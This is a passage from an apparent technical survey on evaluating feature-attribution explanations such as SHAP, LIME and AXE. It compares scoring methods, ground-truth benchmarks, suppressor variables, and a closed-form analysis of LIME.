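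Interactions are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, and neither raises it alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, so credit history and utilisation get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Utilisation and the delinquency would score higher on comprehensiveness, because replacing both lowers the risk score by 7, against 5.5 for the two factors in the notice.

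Shanklin and colleagues show why lenders should not, as a general rule, rank factors by what happens when each one changes alone. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, then fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. They leave open how to treat interactions. A lender that uses Shapley values would have to argue that dividing joint effects among factors matters more here than showing applicants which corrections would help them most.

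## AXE: scoring features by how well they predict the model's output

Rawal and colleagues proposed a score called AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation). If an explanation has found the important features, those features alone should be enough to predict the model's output. AXE tests this using real inputs and the outputs the model has already produced for them. It does not query the model on altered inputs, as deletion scores do, or train new models, as ROAR does. It is designed for feature attributions on tabular data and for models that give a yes-or-no answer.

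### Three principles

Rawal and colleagues base AXE on three requirements for any score:

- *Local contextualization*: the score should not always favour the same explanation for every input. A model may rely on glucose for one patient and on age for another.
- *Model relativism*: the score should not always favour the same explanation for every model. Comparing a heatmap with an outline of the animal violates this, because the outline stays the same whatever the model uses.
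- *On-manifold evaluation*: if the model's behaviour changes only on inputs unlike the real data, the score should stay the same. The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.

Local contextualization and model relativism rule out judging explanations against a fixed ground truth, including, the paper argues, the coefficients of a linear model. On-manifold evaluation rules out the prediction gaps PGI and PGU, which depend on the model's response to noisy inputs. This last requirement is also the most contestable, since some facts about a model only show up on altered inputs.

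### The algorithm

AXE has two settings, the number of features $n$ and the number of neighbours $k$.

1. Run the explainer on an input $x$ and keep the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Remove all other columns from the dataset.
3. Find the $k$ inputs closest to $x$ on the remaining columns.
4. Predict the model's output for $x$ from its outputs for those neighbours.
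5. Repeat this for every input and compute the share of correct predictions.

AXE predicts the model's output rather than the true label, so an explanation of a wrong diagnosis can still get a perfect score. It compares each input with its neighbours on that input's own top $n$ features, because using the same features for every input would only measure how predictive those features are overall. Researchers can avoid choosing one $n$ by computing the score for every $n$ and taking the area under the curve, which also makes the score depend on the order of the features. The printed algorithm doesn't exclude an input $x$ from its own neighbours, but it should, because with one neighbour ($k=1$) almost any explanation would otherwise get a perfect score.

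Let $S$ be the set of top features. In a large dataset, the share of neighbours with the same output as $x$ approximates

$$P\bigl(f(X)=f(x)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr),$$

where $X$ is a randomly chosen real input. This is close to the precision of an anchor that fixes the features in $S$, except that AXE uses real inputs where Anchors uses perturbed ones. The formula also identifies the explainer that does best on AXE, namely one that picks the features for which this probability is highest. The objection that Rawal and colleagues raise against PGI, that a score can favour a particular explainer by definition, therefore applies to AXE as well.

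They used AXE with $n=4$ and $k=5$ on the four contradictory explanations of one diabetes prediction:

| Explainer | AXE score | Neighbours also classified as diabetic |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 4 of 5 |
| LIME | 0.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Gradients | 0.4 | 2 of 5 |

Rawal and colleagues conclude that the SHAP explanation is the most useful for predicting the network's behaviour. Five neighbours of one patient are weak evidence for this, and the scores of SHAP and integrated gradients differ by only one neighbour. According to Selbæk and Hammer, about 35% of the 768 patients in this dataset have diabetes. If the network diagnoses about as many, five patients picked at random would give an average score of 0.35, so the gradients explanation did hardly better than chance.

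The scores also don't resolve the original contradiction. SHAP gave body-mass index a negative attribution and LIME gave it a positive one, but the scores don't show which sign is right because AXE ignores signs. Reversing every sign in the SHAP explanation would leave its score at 1.0.

### A test with four clusters

To compare AXE with PGI, Rawal and colleagues generated four clusters of 5,000 points each, centred at $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$. As before, the model predicts 1 if the first feature, $x_1$, is above zero and ignores the second, $x_2$, and the input is $(2,2)$.

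If an explanation ranks $x_1$ first, AXE uses neighbours with $x_1$ near 2. These come from the two right-hand clusters, where the model predicts 1, so the score is about 1.0. If an explanation ranks $x_2$ first, AXE uses neighbours with $x_2$ near 2. These come from the two upper clusters, one on each side of the boundary, so the model predicts 1 for only about half of them and the score is about 0.5. AXE gave the correct ranking for every $k$ from 1 to 10,000. This limit matches the number of points in the two right-hand clusters, and a larger $k$ would bring in points from the left.

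PGI is exactly zero for an explanation that ranks $x_2$ first. For one that ranks $x_1$ first, it depends on how often the noise crosses the decision boundary, 2 units to the left. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

$$\mathrm{PGI}_1=\Phi(-2/\sigma).$$

This is always above zero in theory, so PGI ranks $x_1$ first. But a researcher who draws 1,000 noisy copies with $\sigma=0.5$ will almost certainly see no crossing and get zero for both explanations.

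The example puts PGI at somewhat of a disadvantage because the model outputs only 0 or 1. If the model returned a probability that rose smoothly with $x_1$, even slight noise would change the output, and PGI would rank $x_1$ first. The problem remains for models whose output is constant over whole regions, such as decision trees.

A small change to the model makes the same data difficult for AXE. Suppose the model predicts 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign. The neighbours of $(2,2)$ on either feature alone split evenly between predictions of 0 and 1. With $n=1$, each feature therefore scores 0.5, the same as a column of random numbers. AXE needs $n=2$ to detect that the two features matter, so using every $n$ is safer than using a single $n$.

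### Models altered to hide a protected attribute

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE on classifiers designed to fool LIME or SHAP. These classifiers decide real cases by gender or race but lead the explainer to highlight a harmless "foil" feature instead. The data covered loan applicants (German Credit), criminal defendants (COMPAS) and crime rates in communities (Communities and Crime). The ten settings differed in the dataset, the explainer to be fooled and the number of foils (one or two).

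The explanations were constructed by hand, each with a single important feature. A score passed if explanations with the protected attribute got a better average than explanations with any foil. AXE passed in all ten settings, PGI failed in three and PGU failed in seven. Four of the settings, each with one foil, show how the averages compare:

| Data and fooled explainer | AXE: protected | AXE: foil | AXE: other features | PGI: protected | PGI: foil | PGI: other features |
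|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, LIME | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.617 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.018 |
| COMPAS, LIME | 0.992 | 0.739 | 0.534 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.067 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 0.968 | 0.761 | 0.527 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.103 | 0 | 0.029 |

AXE passes by wide margins. Over the ten settings, the protected attribute never scored below 0.955 and no foil scored above 0.765. Some of PGU's failures are near-ties, such as 0.481 for the protected attribute against 0.479 for the foil, where lower is better. But the pass rule makes it easier for PGI and PGU to pass, because it ignores all the other features. PGI passed on COMPAS with LIME even though the other features averaged about ten times the score of the protected attribute. If the protected attribute had to score better than those features too, PGI would pass in four settings and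 PGU in two, while AXE would still pass in all ten.

This is good evidence against relying on PGI or PGU in an audit. It is weaker evidence that AXE works well in general, because the test suits AXE's design. AXE uses only the model's outputs on real inputs, and the alteration leaves those outputs almost unchanged. Each model also decides by a single feature, so inputs with the same value of that feature nearly always get the same output. A model that relied a little on each of ten features would be a harder test.

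In a separate comparison on four datasets, Rawal and colleagues included an explainer that returns random numbers. It ranked particularly high on PGI and PGU. AXE's results were broadly similar for $k=1$, 3, 5 and 9.

### A feature can be predictive without being used

Suppose a lender's data include both annual and monthly income, with annual income always twelve times monthly income, and the model uses only annual income. The applicants closest to someone in annual income are also the closest in monthly income, so AXE gives both features the same score. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. Changing monthly income alone would show that the model ignores it, but AXE never makes such a change.

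AXE can even score an unused feature higher than one the model uses. Suppose a model predicts 1 when $a+b>0$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The dataset also has a column containing their sum, which the model does not use. Consider the input $a=b=1$. The model predicts 1 for about 84% of inputs with $a$ near 1, since $\Phi(1)=0.84$, and for all inputs whose sum is near 2. With $n=1$, AXE therefore prefers an explanation that credits the unused column over one that credits $a$.

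The problem comes from on-manifold evaluation, so replacing nearest neighbours with another classifier wouldn't help. A model that uses annual income and one that uses twelve times monthly income give the same output for every real applicant. They differ only when the two columns contradict each other, which never happens in the data. On-manifold evaluation therefore gives any explanation the same score for both models.

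Rawal and colleagues want a score based on predictive value. They cite several user studies to argue that explanations are useful when they help people predict what a model will do, and monthly income is as good as annual income for that purpose. They also argue that the explanation of a real case shouldn't depend on how the model treats a different, artificial one.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied the same choice for Shapley values. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body-mass index. Body-mass index got a Shapley value of zero when they treated features as if they could vary independently, but it got some of the credit when they took correlations into account, even though the model did not use it.

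Chen and colleagues argue that the preferable result depends on the purpose, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants set their highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. Following the ranking that ignored correlations reduced their predicted risk of default far more, because changing a feature the model doesn't use has no effect. In the second, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that took correlations into account recovered more of the 40. Chen and colleagues still consider attributions that are true to the model the best choice for most uses of explainable AI. The question remains disputed. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing and colleagues, who favour ignoring correlations in almost all cases, and Aas and colleagues, who favour including them in risk management.

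AXE belongs on the "true to the data" side. It suits someone who wants to predict a model's decisions, but not a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. It can also help an auditor. If a lender removes race from its model but keeps postcodes that predict race, AXE can reveal the connection by giving race a high score, though that score wouldn't prove that the model uses race directly.

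### Models with equal accuracy

In their 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues apply these ideas to a *Rashomon set*, a group of models that perform about equally well. Accuracy can't help a developer choose between such models, but explanations might, for instance by revealing that one relies on gender. The researchers therefore tighten model relativism to require that a score favour different explanations when models reach similar predictions by different mechanisms. Under on-manifold evaluation, the score should still favour the same explanation when models differ only on unrealistic inputs. The evidence comes from the same ten altered models, now presented as members of Rashomon sets.

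The two requirements conflict for the models that read annual and monthly income. The models should get different explanations because their mechanisms differ, but the same explanation because their outputs on real data are identical. The conflict disappears only if "mechanism" means behaviour on real data. Rawal and colleagues treat the altered models this way, and say that AXE can distinguish members of a Rashomon set that make different predictions.

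This limits AXE where a developer would most need it. If two models disagree on 2% of inputs, the average share of agreeing neighbours for any fixed set of features can differ between them by only about 4 percentage points (2 for the inputs and 2 for their neighbours). Song and colleagues showed that ROAR can give a better score to an attribution that carries less information about the model. AXE avoids the simplest form of this problem by predicting outputs instead of labels. But a very accurate model's outputs are almost the same as the labels, so an explainer that ignored the model and always listed the features most predictive of the label could still score well.

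### What the neighbours add to the explanation

AXE takes only a list of features from the explanation and gets everything else from the nearest neighbours. Selbæk and Hammer object to such methods in general, because a flexible learner can recover information that the explanation never contained. They instead rebuild the model's predictions from the attributions themselves. For SHAP, they average the attributions of inputs with similar values of a feature, which gives one curve per feature. For a new input, they read the value from each curve and add the values together. The only parameter they fit is an overall constant.

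They measure the match with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean. On 13 real datasets, SHAP averaged 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Partial dependence, which plots the model's average output as one feature is set to each of its values, averaged 0.702. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive reconstruction. On five synthetic datasets with independent features, SHAP scored 0.005 lower than partial dependence. SHAP's lead over partial dependence on real data therefore depends on correlations between features.

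Unlike AXE, this score penalises attributions with the wrong sign or size. LIME's result rose to 0.762 when Selbæk and Hammer rescaled its curves, so much of its deficit came from attributions of the wrong size. But the score can't distinguish a feature from its copy either. Moving the whole attribution from annual to monthly income leaves every reconstructed prediction on real data unchanged.

Another weakness of predictive scores concerns how an explainer chooses features. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes an explainer that selects a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither feature predicts pneumonia, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis. AXE avoids this problem because it compares the patient with everyone of similar height, whichever feature the explainer chose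 for those people.

AXE is vulnerable to a subtler case, adapted here from an example by Puli and colleagues by removing the randomness from the output. Three binary features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output equals $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$. One explainer selects whichever of $a$ and $b$ determined the output and never selects $c$. Among inputs with the same value of the selected feature, half also have the same $c$ and always have the same output. The other half have the same output half of the time, so 75% of neighbours agree. For an explainer that always selects $c$, only 50% agree. With $n=1$, AXE therefore gives the first explainer a higher score, even though it leaves out the feature that determines whether $a$ or $b$ matters.

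Puli and colleagues give a medical version. For patients with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is informative about the risk of death. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the blood test, which is the reason for looking at the scan. They prove that EVAL-X, an older score that also predicts from the selected values, can rank such explanations highest when only one feature is allowed. Their own score, STRIPE-X, adds a test of whether the choice of features carries information beyond the features' values.

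## Tests on models and data whose workings are known

AXE and the deletion scores don't require a known right answer because they are meant for models whose workings are unknown. Researchers can instead test an explainer on a case they built so that the right answer is known. They still collect explanations for many inputs, score each one and average the scores, but each score now measures how far an explanation is from the right answer, rather than some effect that a good explanation should have.

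To know the correct explanation, researchers can use a simple model and read its coefficients, or the path an input takes through a decision tree. They can also plant a pattern in the data, such as a shape that differs between two classes of images, and train a network to tell the classes apart. Coefficients and paths show what the model computes, but a network trained on planted data may have learned only part of the pattern.

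### Answers read from the model

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, took their answers from two classic classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability $p$ by way of an S-shaped curve, so the features' contributions don't add up to the probability. They do add up to its log-odds:

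$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_j w_jx_j.$$

The researchers treat $w_jx_j$ as the true importance of feature $j$. Naive Bayes models each feature separately within each class, so its log-odds are a similar sum. Each feature contributes the logarithm of how many times likelier its value is in one class than in the other. All the explainers have to explain the log-odds instead of the probability, so that their explanations and the true importances describe the same quantity.

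They tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI) on 20 tabular datasets. LPI replaces a feature's value with values from other rows of the data and averages the change in output. The score was Spearman's rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the true contributions. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For logistic regression, the averages depended heavily on how the researchers had scaled the numerical features before training:

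| Scaling of the features | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.497 | 0.396 | **0.550** |
| Min-max (from 0 to 1) | 0.150 | **0.397** | 0.165 |
| Robust (based on the median and quartiles) | 0.315 | **0.618** | 0.303 |

Scaling barely affected the models' accuracy. With standardised features, the top method depended on the similarity measure, with LPI first on rank correlation and LIME first on cosine and Euclidean similarity. These results are averages, and scores varied widely between datasets. SHAP scored 0.898 on banknotes and −0.301 on insurance data, where its order was closer to the reverse of the right one.

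Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were surprised that LPI did so well and had no explanation for it. The result is even stranger because, on a linear function, LPI as they define it returns $w_j(\mathbb{E}[x_j]-x_j)$, which is the Shapley value with its sign reversed. The score ignores signs, so LPI and an exact version of SHAP should have tied. Since standardised features have a mean of zero, both should also have matched $w_jx_j$ and scored close to 1 on purely numerical data. But on the diabetes data, which are purely numerical, SHAP scored 0.856 and LPI 0.593. The shortfall must come from how the researchers ran the explainers, for instance from the reference data or a detail of the code. The experiment therefore tests particular software with particular settings, and provides very little evidence about whether Shapley values or permutations are the better idea.

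Decision trees provide another kind of answer to check explanations against. A tree sends each input down a path of yes-or-no questions, and features not on the path had no direct part in the prediction. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage (2022), in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths*, applied this to models that rank documents by relevance to a search query. They credited each feature in two ways, by the change in the predicted value at each split that uses it and by its share of the splits on the path. In their example, a document passes four splits on four different features, so by share of splits each gets 0.25 and all other features get zero. Credit by change in value is much less even, because the first split alone raises the prediction from 0.375 to 0.606.

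They introduced the version based on shares partly because the changes in value are biased towards features used deep in the tree. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let a tree output 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the tree splits on $a$ first, its value for the input $a=b=1$ goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1, so $a$ gets 0.25 and $b$ gets 0.5. Splitting on $b$ first swaps these amounts. The two trees return the same output for every input, so an explainer that only queries the model can't match both sets of amounts.

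Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage tested two relatives of LIME, called LIRME and EXS, on a tree of depth 4 and on LambdaMART, a ranking model that here combined three trees of depth 20. Rank correlations reached only about 0.3 on the single tree and between 0.12 and 0.14 on LambdaMART. The researchers call these values negligible, but even a good explanation can score low on this measure. The data have 49 features, and the single tree uses at most four of them per document. When it uses four, an explanation that ranks exactly those four on top and gives the other 45 slightly different small scores has a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the version based on shares, because that version ties all 45 at zero. The LambdaMART model also ranked documents very badly (it scored 0.066 out of a maximum of 1), so it poorly represents the ranking models used in practice.

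### Answers planted in the data

Amiri, Weber and colleagues, in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, started from equations. Their smallest dataset has 54 loan applications with three features, each on a four-step scale: job history $x_1$ (from 2 to 5), credit score $x_2$ and debt ratio $x_3$ (both from 0 to 3). For applicants with a job, the rule is to accept if

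$$8(x_1-2)^2+3x_2^3-x_3^4+4\;\ge\;32.$$

Two larger datasets use formulas for the energy consumption of household travel. The researchers trained neural networks on the data and ran LIME on inputs that the networks classified correctly.

Knowing the equation does not settle how important a feature is. For an applicant with $x_1=3$, $x_2=2$ and $x_3=1$, the left-hand side is 35. The credit score contributes 24 of that, while the slope with respect to the credit score is 36. Amiri and colleagues avoided choosing between these two measures. They took the real data points closest to the input, fitted the same kind of linear regression that LIME fits in its last step, and treated its coefficients as the right answer. The test therefore checks whether LIME's artificial points lead to the same fit as real ones, not whether a linear fit is a good explanation.

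LIME's explanations mostly didn't match the right answers. On the loan data, with 25 samples per explanation, LIME put the three features in the right order 17.9% of the time, compared with one time in six for random guessing. On one of the travel datasets, with four features, it did so 0.08% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. A result so far below chance suggests a systematic difference between the two fits rather than noise. The test itself could also mislead. On the loan data, LIME appeared to do best with only five samples, because regressions on so few points often returned coefficients of zero in the supposed right answer, and zero is rarely far from any other coefficient. Amiri and colleagues discounted this result, and concluded that LIME would improve if users could tell it which values a feature can take.

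Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted shapes in images. Each image has 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. The benchmark has one linear and three non-linear problems:

| Problem | What separates the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same two shapes, multiplied with the background |
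| Rigid | A T or an L in a random place, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image; in one class both are added or both subtracted, in the other one is added and one subtracted |

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise (where neighbouring pixels resemble each other) or a real photograph. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination and trained two kinds of neural network, plus a linear model where the problem allowed it. They adjusted the visibility of the shapes until the networks were right at least 80% of the time on average, then ran 16 explainers on correctly classified images. One score is the share of total importance that falls on the planted pixels. Two tetrominoes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, so a random map would score about 12.5%, or slightly more because the researchers blurred the shapes' edges.

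No explainer was best overall. Two networks with similar accuracy on the same problem could have very different explanations. Explainers scored worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise in most cases. Clark and colleagues included four baselines that don't use the model, and one of them, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all the explainers on the rigid and XOR problems with smoothed noise.

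That result counts against the explainers, but it also raises doubts about the benchmark. Clark and colleagues concede that the shapes in the rigid problem were unusually easy to see, which helped the edge detector. The benchmark also violates Rawal and colleagues' principle of model relativism because the right answer is the same for every network, which lets a method that ignores the model win. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network might recognise the T from one of its arms, in which case an explanation that marked only that arm would be accurate. The share of importance on planted pixels doesn't penalise such an explanation, because only importance outside the shapes lowers it.

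### Coefficient or contribution

The correct explanation is open to dispute even for a linear model. OpenXAI, the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, uses the coefficients of a logistic regression as the ground truth. Rawal and colleagues object that this gives every input the same explanation.

Rawal and colleagues also object to scores that measure agreement with the model's coefficients. These scores measure how many top features the explanation and the coefficients share, or check whether their ranks and signs match. If a model has the weights $(0.7, 0.3)$, every explanation that gives both features positive numbers, with the larger one first, gets the same perfect score. The same explanations would also score perfectly if the model's weights were $(0.99, 0.01)$, $(0.99, 0.98)$ or $(0.02, 0.01)$. They call it absurd that a score can't distinguish such different models.

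This second objection is a valid criticism of the scores, but not of using coefficients as an answer. A score that compares sizes, such as the distance between the two lists of numbers, would distinguish $(0.7, 0.3)$ from $(0.99, 0.01)$. The first objection depends on what the explainer is supposed to report. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so an explainer that reports slopes should give the same slopes for every input.

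The contributions $w_jx_j$ do vary between inputs, but they depend on where zero lies on each feature's scale. For the earlier patient with a body-mass index of 27, where the average is 32 and the weight is 0.02, the contribution on the usual scale is $0.02\times27=0.54$. If someone subtracts the average from every patient's index before training, the contribution becomes $-0.10$, and the model's constant term rises by 0.64 to compensate. Every prediction stays the same, but the supposedly true contribution changes sign. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defend their answer as the only decomposition that the model uses, which holds only for a given choice of zero points. This is also one reason to expect their rankings to change with the scaling of the data.

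Their own example has the same difficulty. A logistic regression gives two binary features a weight of 0.422 each, and the input is $(1, 0)$. The contributions are 0.422 and 0, so the second feature counts as irrelevant only because its value is 0. If both features are 1 half of the time, the Shapley values are 0.211 and −0.211, which makes the features equally important. Each answer is correct for its reference point, which is an input of all zeros for the contributions and an average input for the Shapley values.

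### Suppressor variables

A harder dispute concerns features that a model needs but that reveal nothing about the target on their own. Let $z$ be the signal, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let $\eta$ be random noise. The task is to predict $z$ from two measurements:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta.$$

The best model is $f(x)=x_1-x_2$, because subtracting the pure noise $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers $z$ exactly. So $x_2$ gets the weight −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of $x_1$, although on its own it predicts $z$ no better than chance. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*.

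The following attributions are for the input with $z=1$ and $\eta=-0.8$, so that $x_1=0.2$ and $x_2=-0.8$. The noise has a standard normal distribution.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley values, features treated as independent | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Shapley values, correlations taken into account | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Covariance of the feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

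Taking correlations into account, which Chen and colleagues describe as being true to the data, reduces the credit for $x_2$ but doesn't remove it, because the sign of $z$ is almost unpredictable from $x_1=0.2$ alone and is determined once $x_2$ is known too. The proxy scores also disagree. Replacing $x_2$ with its average lowers the output from 1 to 0.2, while replacing $x_1$ lowers it only to 0.8, so a deletion score ranks $x_2$ first. AXE with one feature ranks $x_1$ first, because about 60% of the inputs with a similar $x_1$ have the same output, compared with 50% of those with a similar $x_2$.

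Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that crediting $x_2$ is an error. In their medical example, a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. If an explainer then lists sex as important, a doctor may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease or, knowing that it doesn't, lose trust in a model that works well. The researchers therefore propose, as a minimum requirement, that a feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target.

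They tested this on images of 8 by 8 pixels. A signal that depended on the class occupied the upper and lower left, and a distractor unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right. All pixels also had correlated noise. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets at several signal strengths and measured how often an explainer ranked a pixel with signal above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off near 0.6, even when the classifier was almost always right. SHAP did moderately well and Anchors did poorly. The methods that came close to 1 all use information about how features vary together in the training data. One of them just computes the covariance of each pixel with the model's output.

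Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the experiment with algebra. They let both features contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and only $x_1$ contain the signal. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c=0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's, so keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. Gradients, LIME, integrated gradients and both common versions of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor whenever $c$ isn't zero. So does a simple deletion score, which measures how much the squared error grows without the feature. For the suppressor $x_2$, this growth is proportional to $c^2s_1^2$. If crediting a suppressor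 is an error, deletion scores therefore can't be used to detect it.

One objection is that the model does use $x_2$, and its predictions get worse without it. If the device that measures $x_2$ breaks, the model fails, and whoever has to repair it needs to know that $x_2$ matters. In the medical example, a man and a woman with the same marker level may get different diagnoses, which an auditor would want to know. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the model can be useful, for example for debugging, but they argue that this influence can't be interpreted from the model alone. The same weights would mean something else if the features were independent, because both features would then carry information about the target.

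In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues go further and question what it means for a model to use a feature. The output of $x_1-x_2$ equals $z$, so it is statistically independent of $x_2$. If the noise changed in the real world, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would shift together and the output would stay the same. They conclude that a high attribution for a protected attribute such as sex doesn't prove that a model bases its decisions on it, since the model may only be removing that attribute's effect on another measurement. They also warn that if patients or borrowers are advised to change a suppressor, the model's output can change without any change in the outcome it predicts.

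The two sides are considering different kinds of change. When the noise changes in the world, the output stays the same. When someone alters only the entry for $x_2$ in the patient's file, the output changes by the same amount. A broken device or a typing error can change a single entry, and so can a move to a hospital that codes sex differently. Doctors who want to learn about the disease are interested in the world, so an explanation that highlights $x_2$ misleads them. But faithfulness concerns what the model does with its input, and an explanation that gives $x_2$ zero leaves out one of the formula's two terms. Benchmarks that penalise credit for suppressors therefore measure whether explanations can be read as facts about the target, rather than whether they are faithful to the model.

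The proposed requirement also excludes features that matter only through interactions. In the XOR problem of *XAI-TRIS*, the T is added in half of the images of each class and subtracted in the other half, and the same is true of the L. No single pixel is associated with the class, so under the strict requirement no pixel may count as important, although the two shapes together determine the class completely. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are related to the target by construction. That works for data they generated themselves, but the construction of real data is unknown, and a statistical test of one feature at a time can't distinguish a suppressor from a feature that is informative only in combination with another.

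Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both a conventional explainer and a test of association pick out. This would protect the doctor from a false conclusion about sex and disease, but it would also hide the model's dependence on sex from the auditor. Publishing the explainer's list and the test's list separately would serve both the doctor and the auditor.

### Simple tests as a filter

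Researchers who run these tests don't usually claim that a good result on a linear model carries over to a deep network, and an explainer that passes still needs to be tested elsewhere. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues defend their design as an early check, because an explainer that fails on a simple task is very unlikely to be accurate on a complex one. Its developers can then drop it before they pay for a study with people.

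Failing an easy test is more informative than passing one. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all new explainers are accurate on complex models, and that 95% of the accurate ones and 60% of the inaccurate ones pass the test. A pass then raises the probability that an explainer is accurate from 50% to 61%, while a failure lowers it to 11%. A pass would raise the probability less if more of the inaccurate explainers passed.

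*XAI-TRIS* describes a method whose success on linear problems didn't carry over. PatternNet, designed partly to deal with suppressors, did very well on these problems in both the 2021 and 2023 benchmarks, but did worse once the shapes could appear anywhere in the image. The earlier results contained a hint of this, because PatternNet's map for a single image looked almost the same as its average map over all images and bore little resemblance to the image itself, which does no harm when the signal is always in the same place.

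The filter needs cases where every reasonable meaning of "important" gives the same answer. A feature that the model ignores, and that is independent of the target and all other features, should get zero whether importance means its coefficient, its contribution or its association with the target. An explainer that keeps giving such a feature a large attribution is broken. SHAP's credit for a suppressor is not a failure of this kind. A developer who discarded SHAP because of it would lose a method that correctly shows how $x_1-x_2$ uses its second input.

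## What LIME returns for linear models and decision trees

When LIME does badly in an experiment, the cause could be the method, its settings or chance. A closed-form formula for LIME's output helps to separate these causes, because it shows how the output depends on the model, the input and the settings. Damien Garreau derived such formulas with Ulrike von Luxburg for tabular data and with Dina Mardaoui for text and images. For linear models and small decision trees, most of what LIME returns is sensible, but some settings make it assign a coefficient of zero to a feature that the model relies on.

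### From least squares to a formula

LIME's last step is a weighted least-squares regression, which has an exact solution. Each altered copy of the input supplies one row of a matrix $Z$. The row consists of a 1 for the intercept, followed by the ones and zeros $z'_1,\dots,z'_d$ that record which pieces of the input survived. $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the copies' weights, and $y$ lists the model's outputs. The coefficients are

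$$\hat\beta=(Z^{\top}WZ)^{-1}Z^{\top}Wy.$$

The copies are random, so $\hat\beta$ changes from run to run. Divided by the number of copies, however, $Z^{\top}WZ$ and $Z^{\top}Wy$ are both averages over the copies, and averages settle down as the number grows. Let $\Sigma$ and $\Gamma$ be the values they approach. With many copies, LIME's coefficients therefore approach

$$\beta=\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma.$$

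The matrix $\Sigma$ depends only on how LIME makes and weights the copies, so it needs to be inverted only once for all models. Only $\Gamma$ depends on the model. Its entries are the expected value of the weight times the model's output and, for each $j$, the expected value of that product times $z'_j$. For a simple model, one can calculate these expected values by hand.

If a model is the sum of two others, its $\Gamma$ is the sum of their $\Gamma$s, and its explanation is the sum of their explanations. For example, LIME's explanation of a random forest that averages 500 trees is the average of its explanations of those trees, apart from sampling noise. Because of this *linearity*, results on very small models are useful for larger ones. Linearity applies to the output that LIME queries, so it covers the log-odds of a logistic regression but not the probability, which is a nonlinear function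 of the log-odds.

The formula is easiest to read when the pieces vary independently of each other among the weighted copies. It then reduces to

$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f(z)\mid z'_j=1\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[f(z)\mid z'_j=0\bigr],$$

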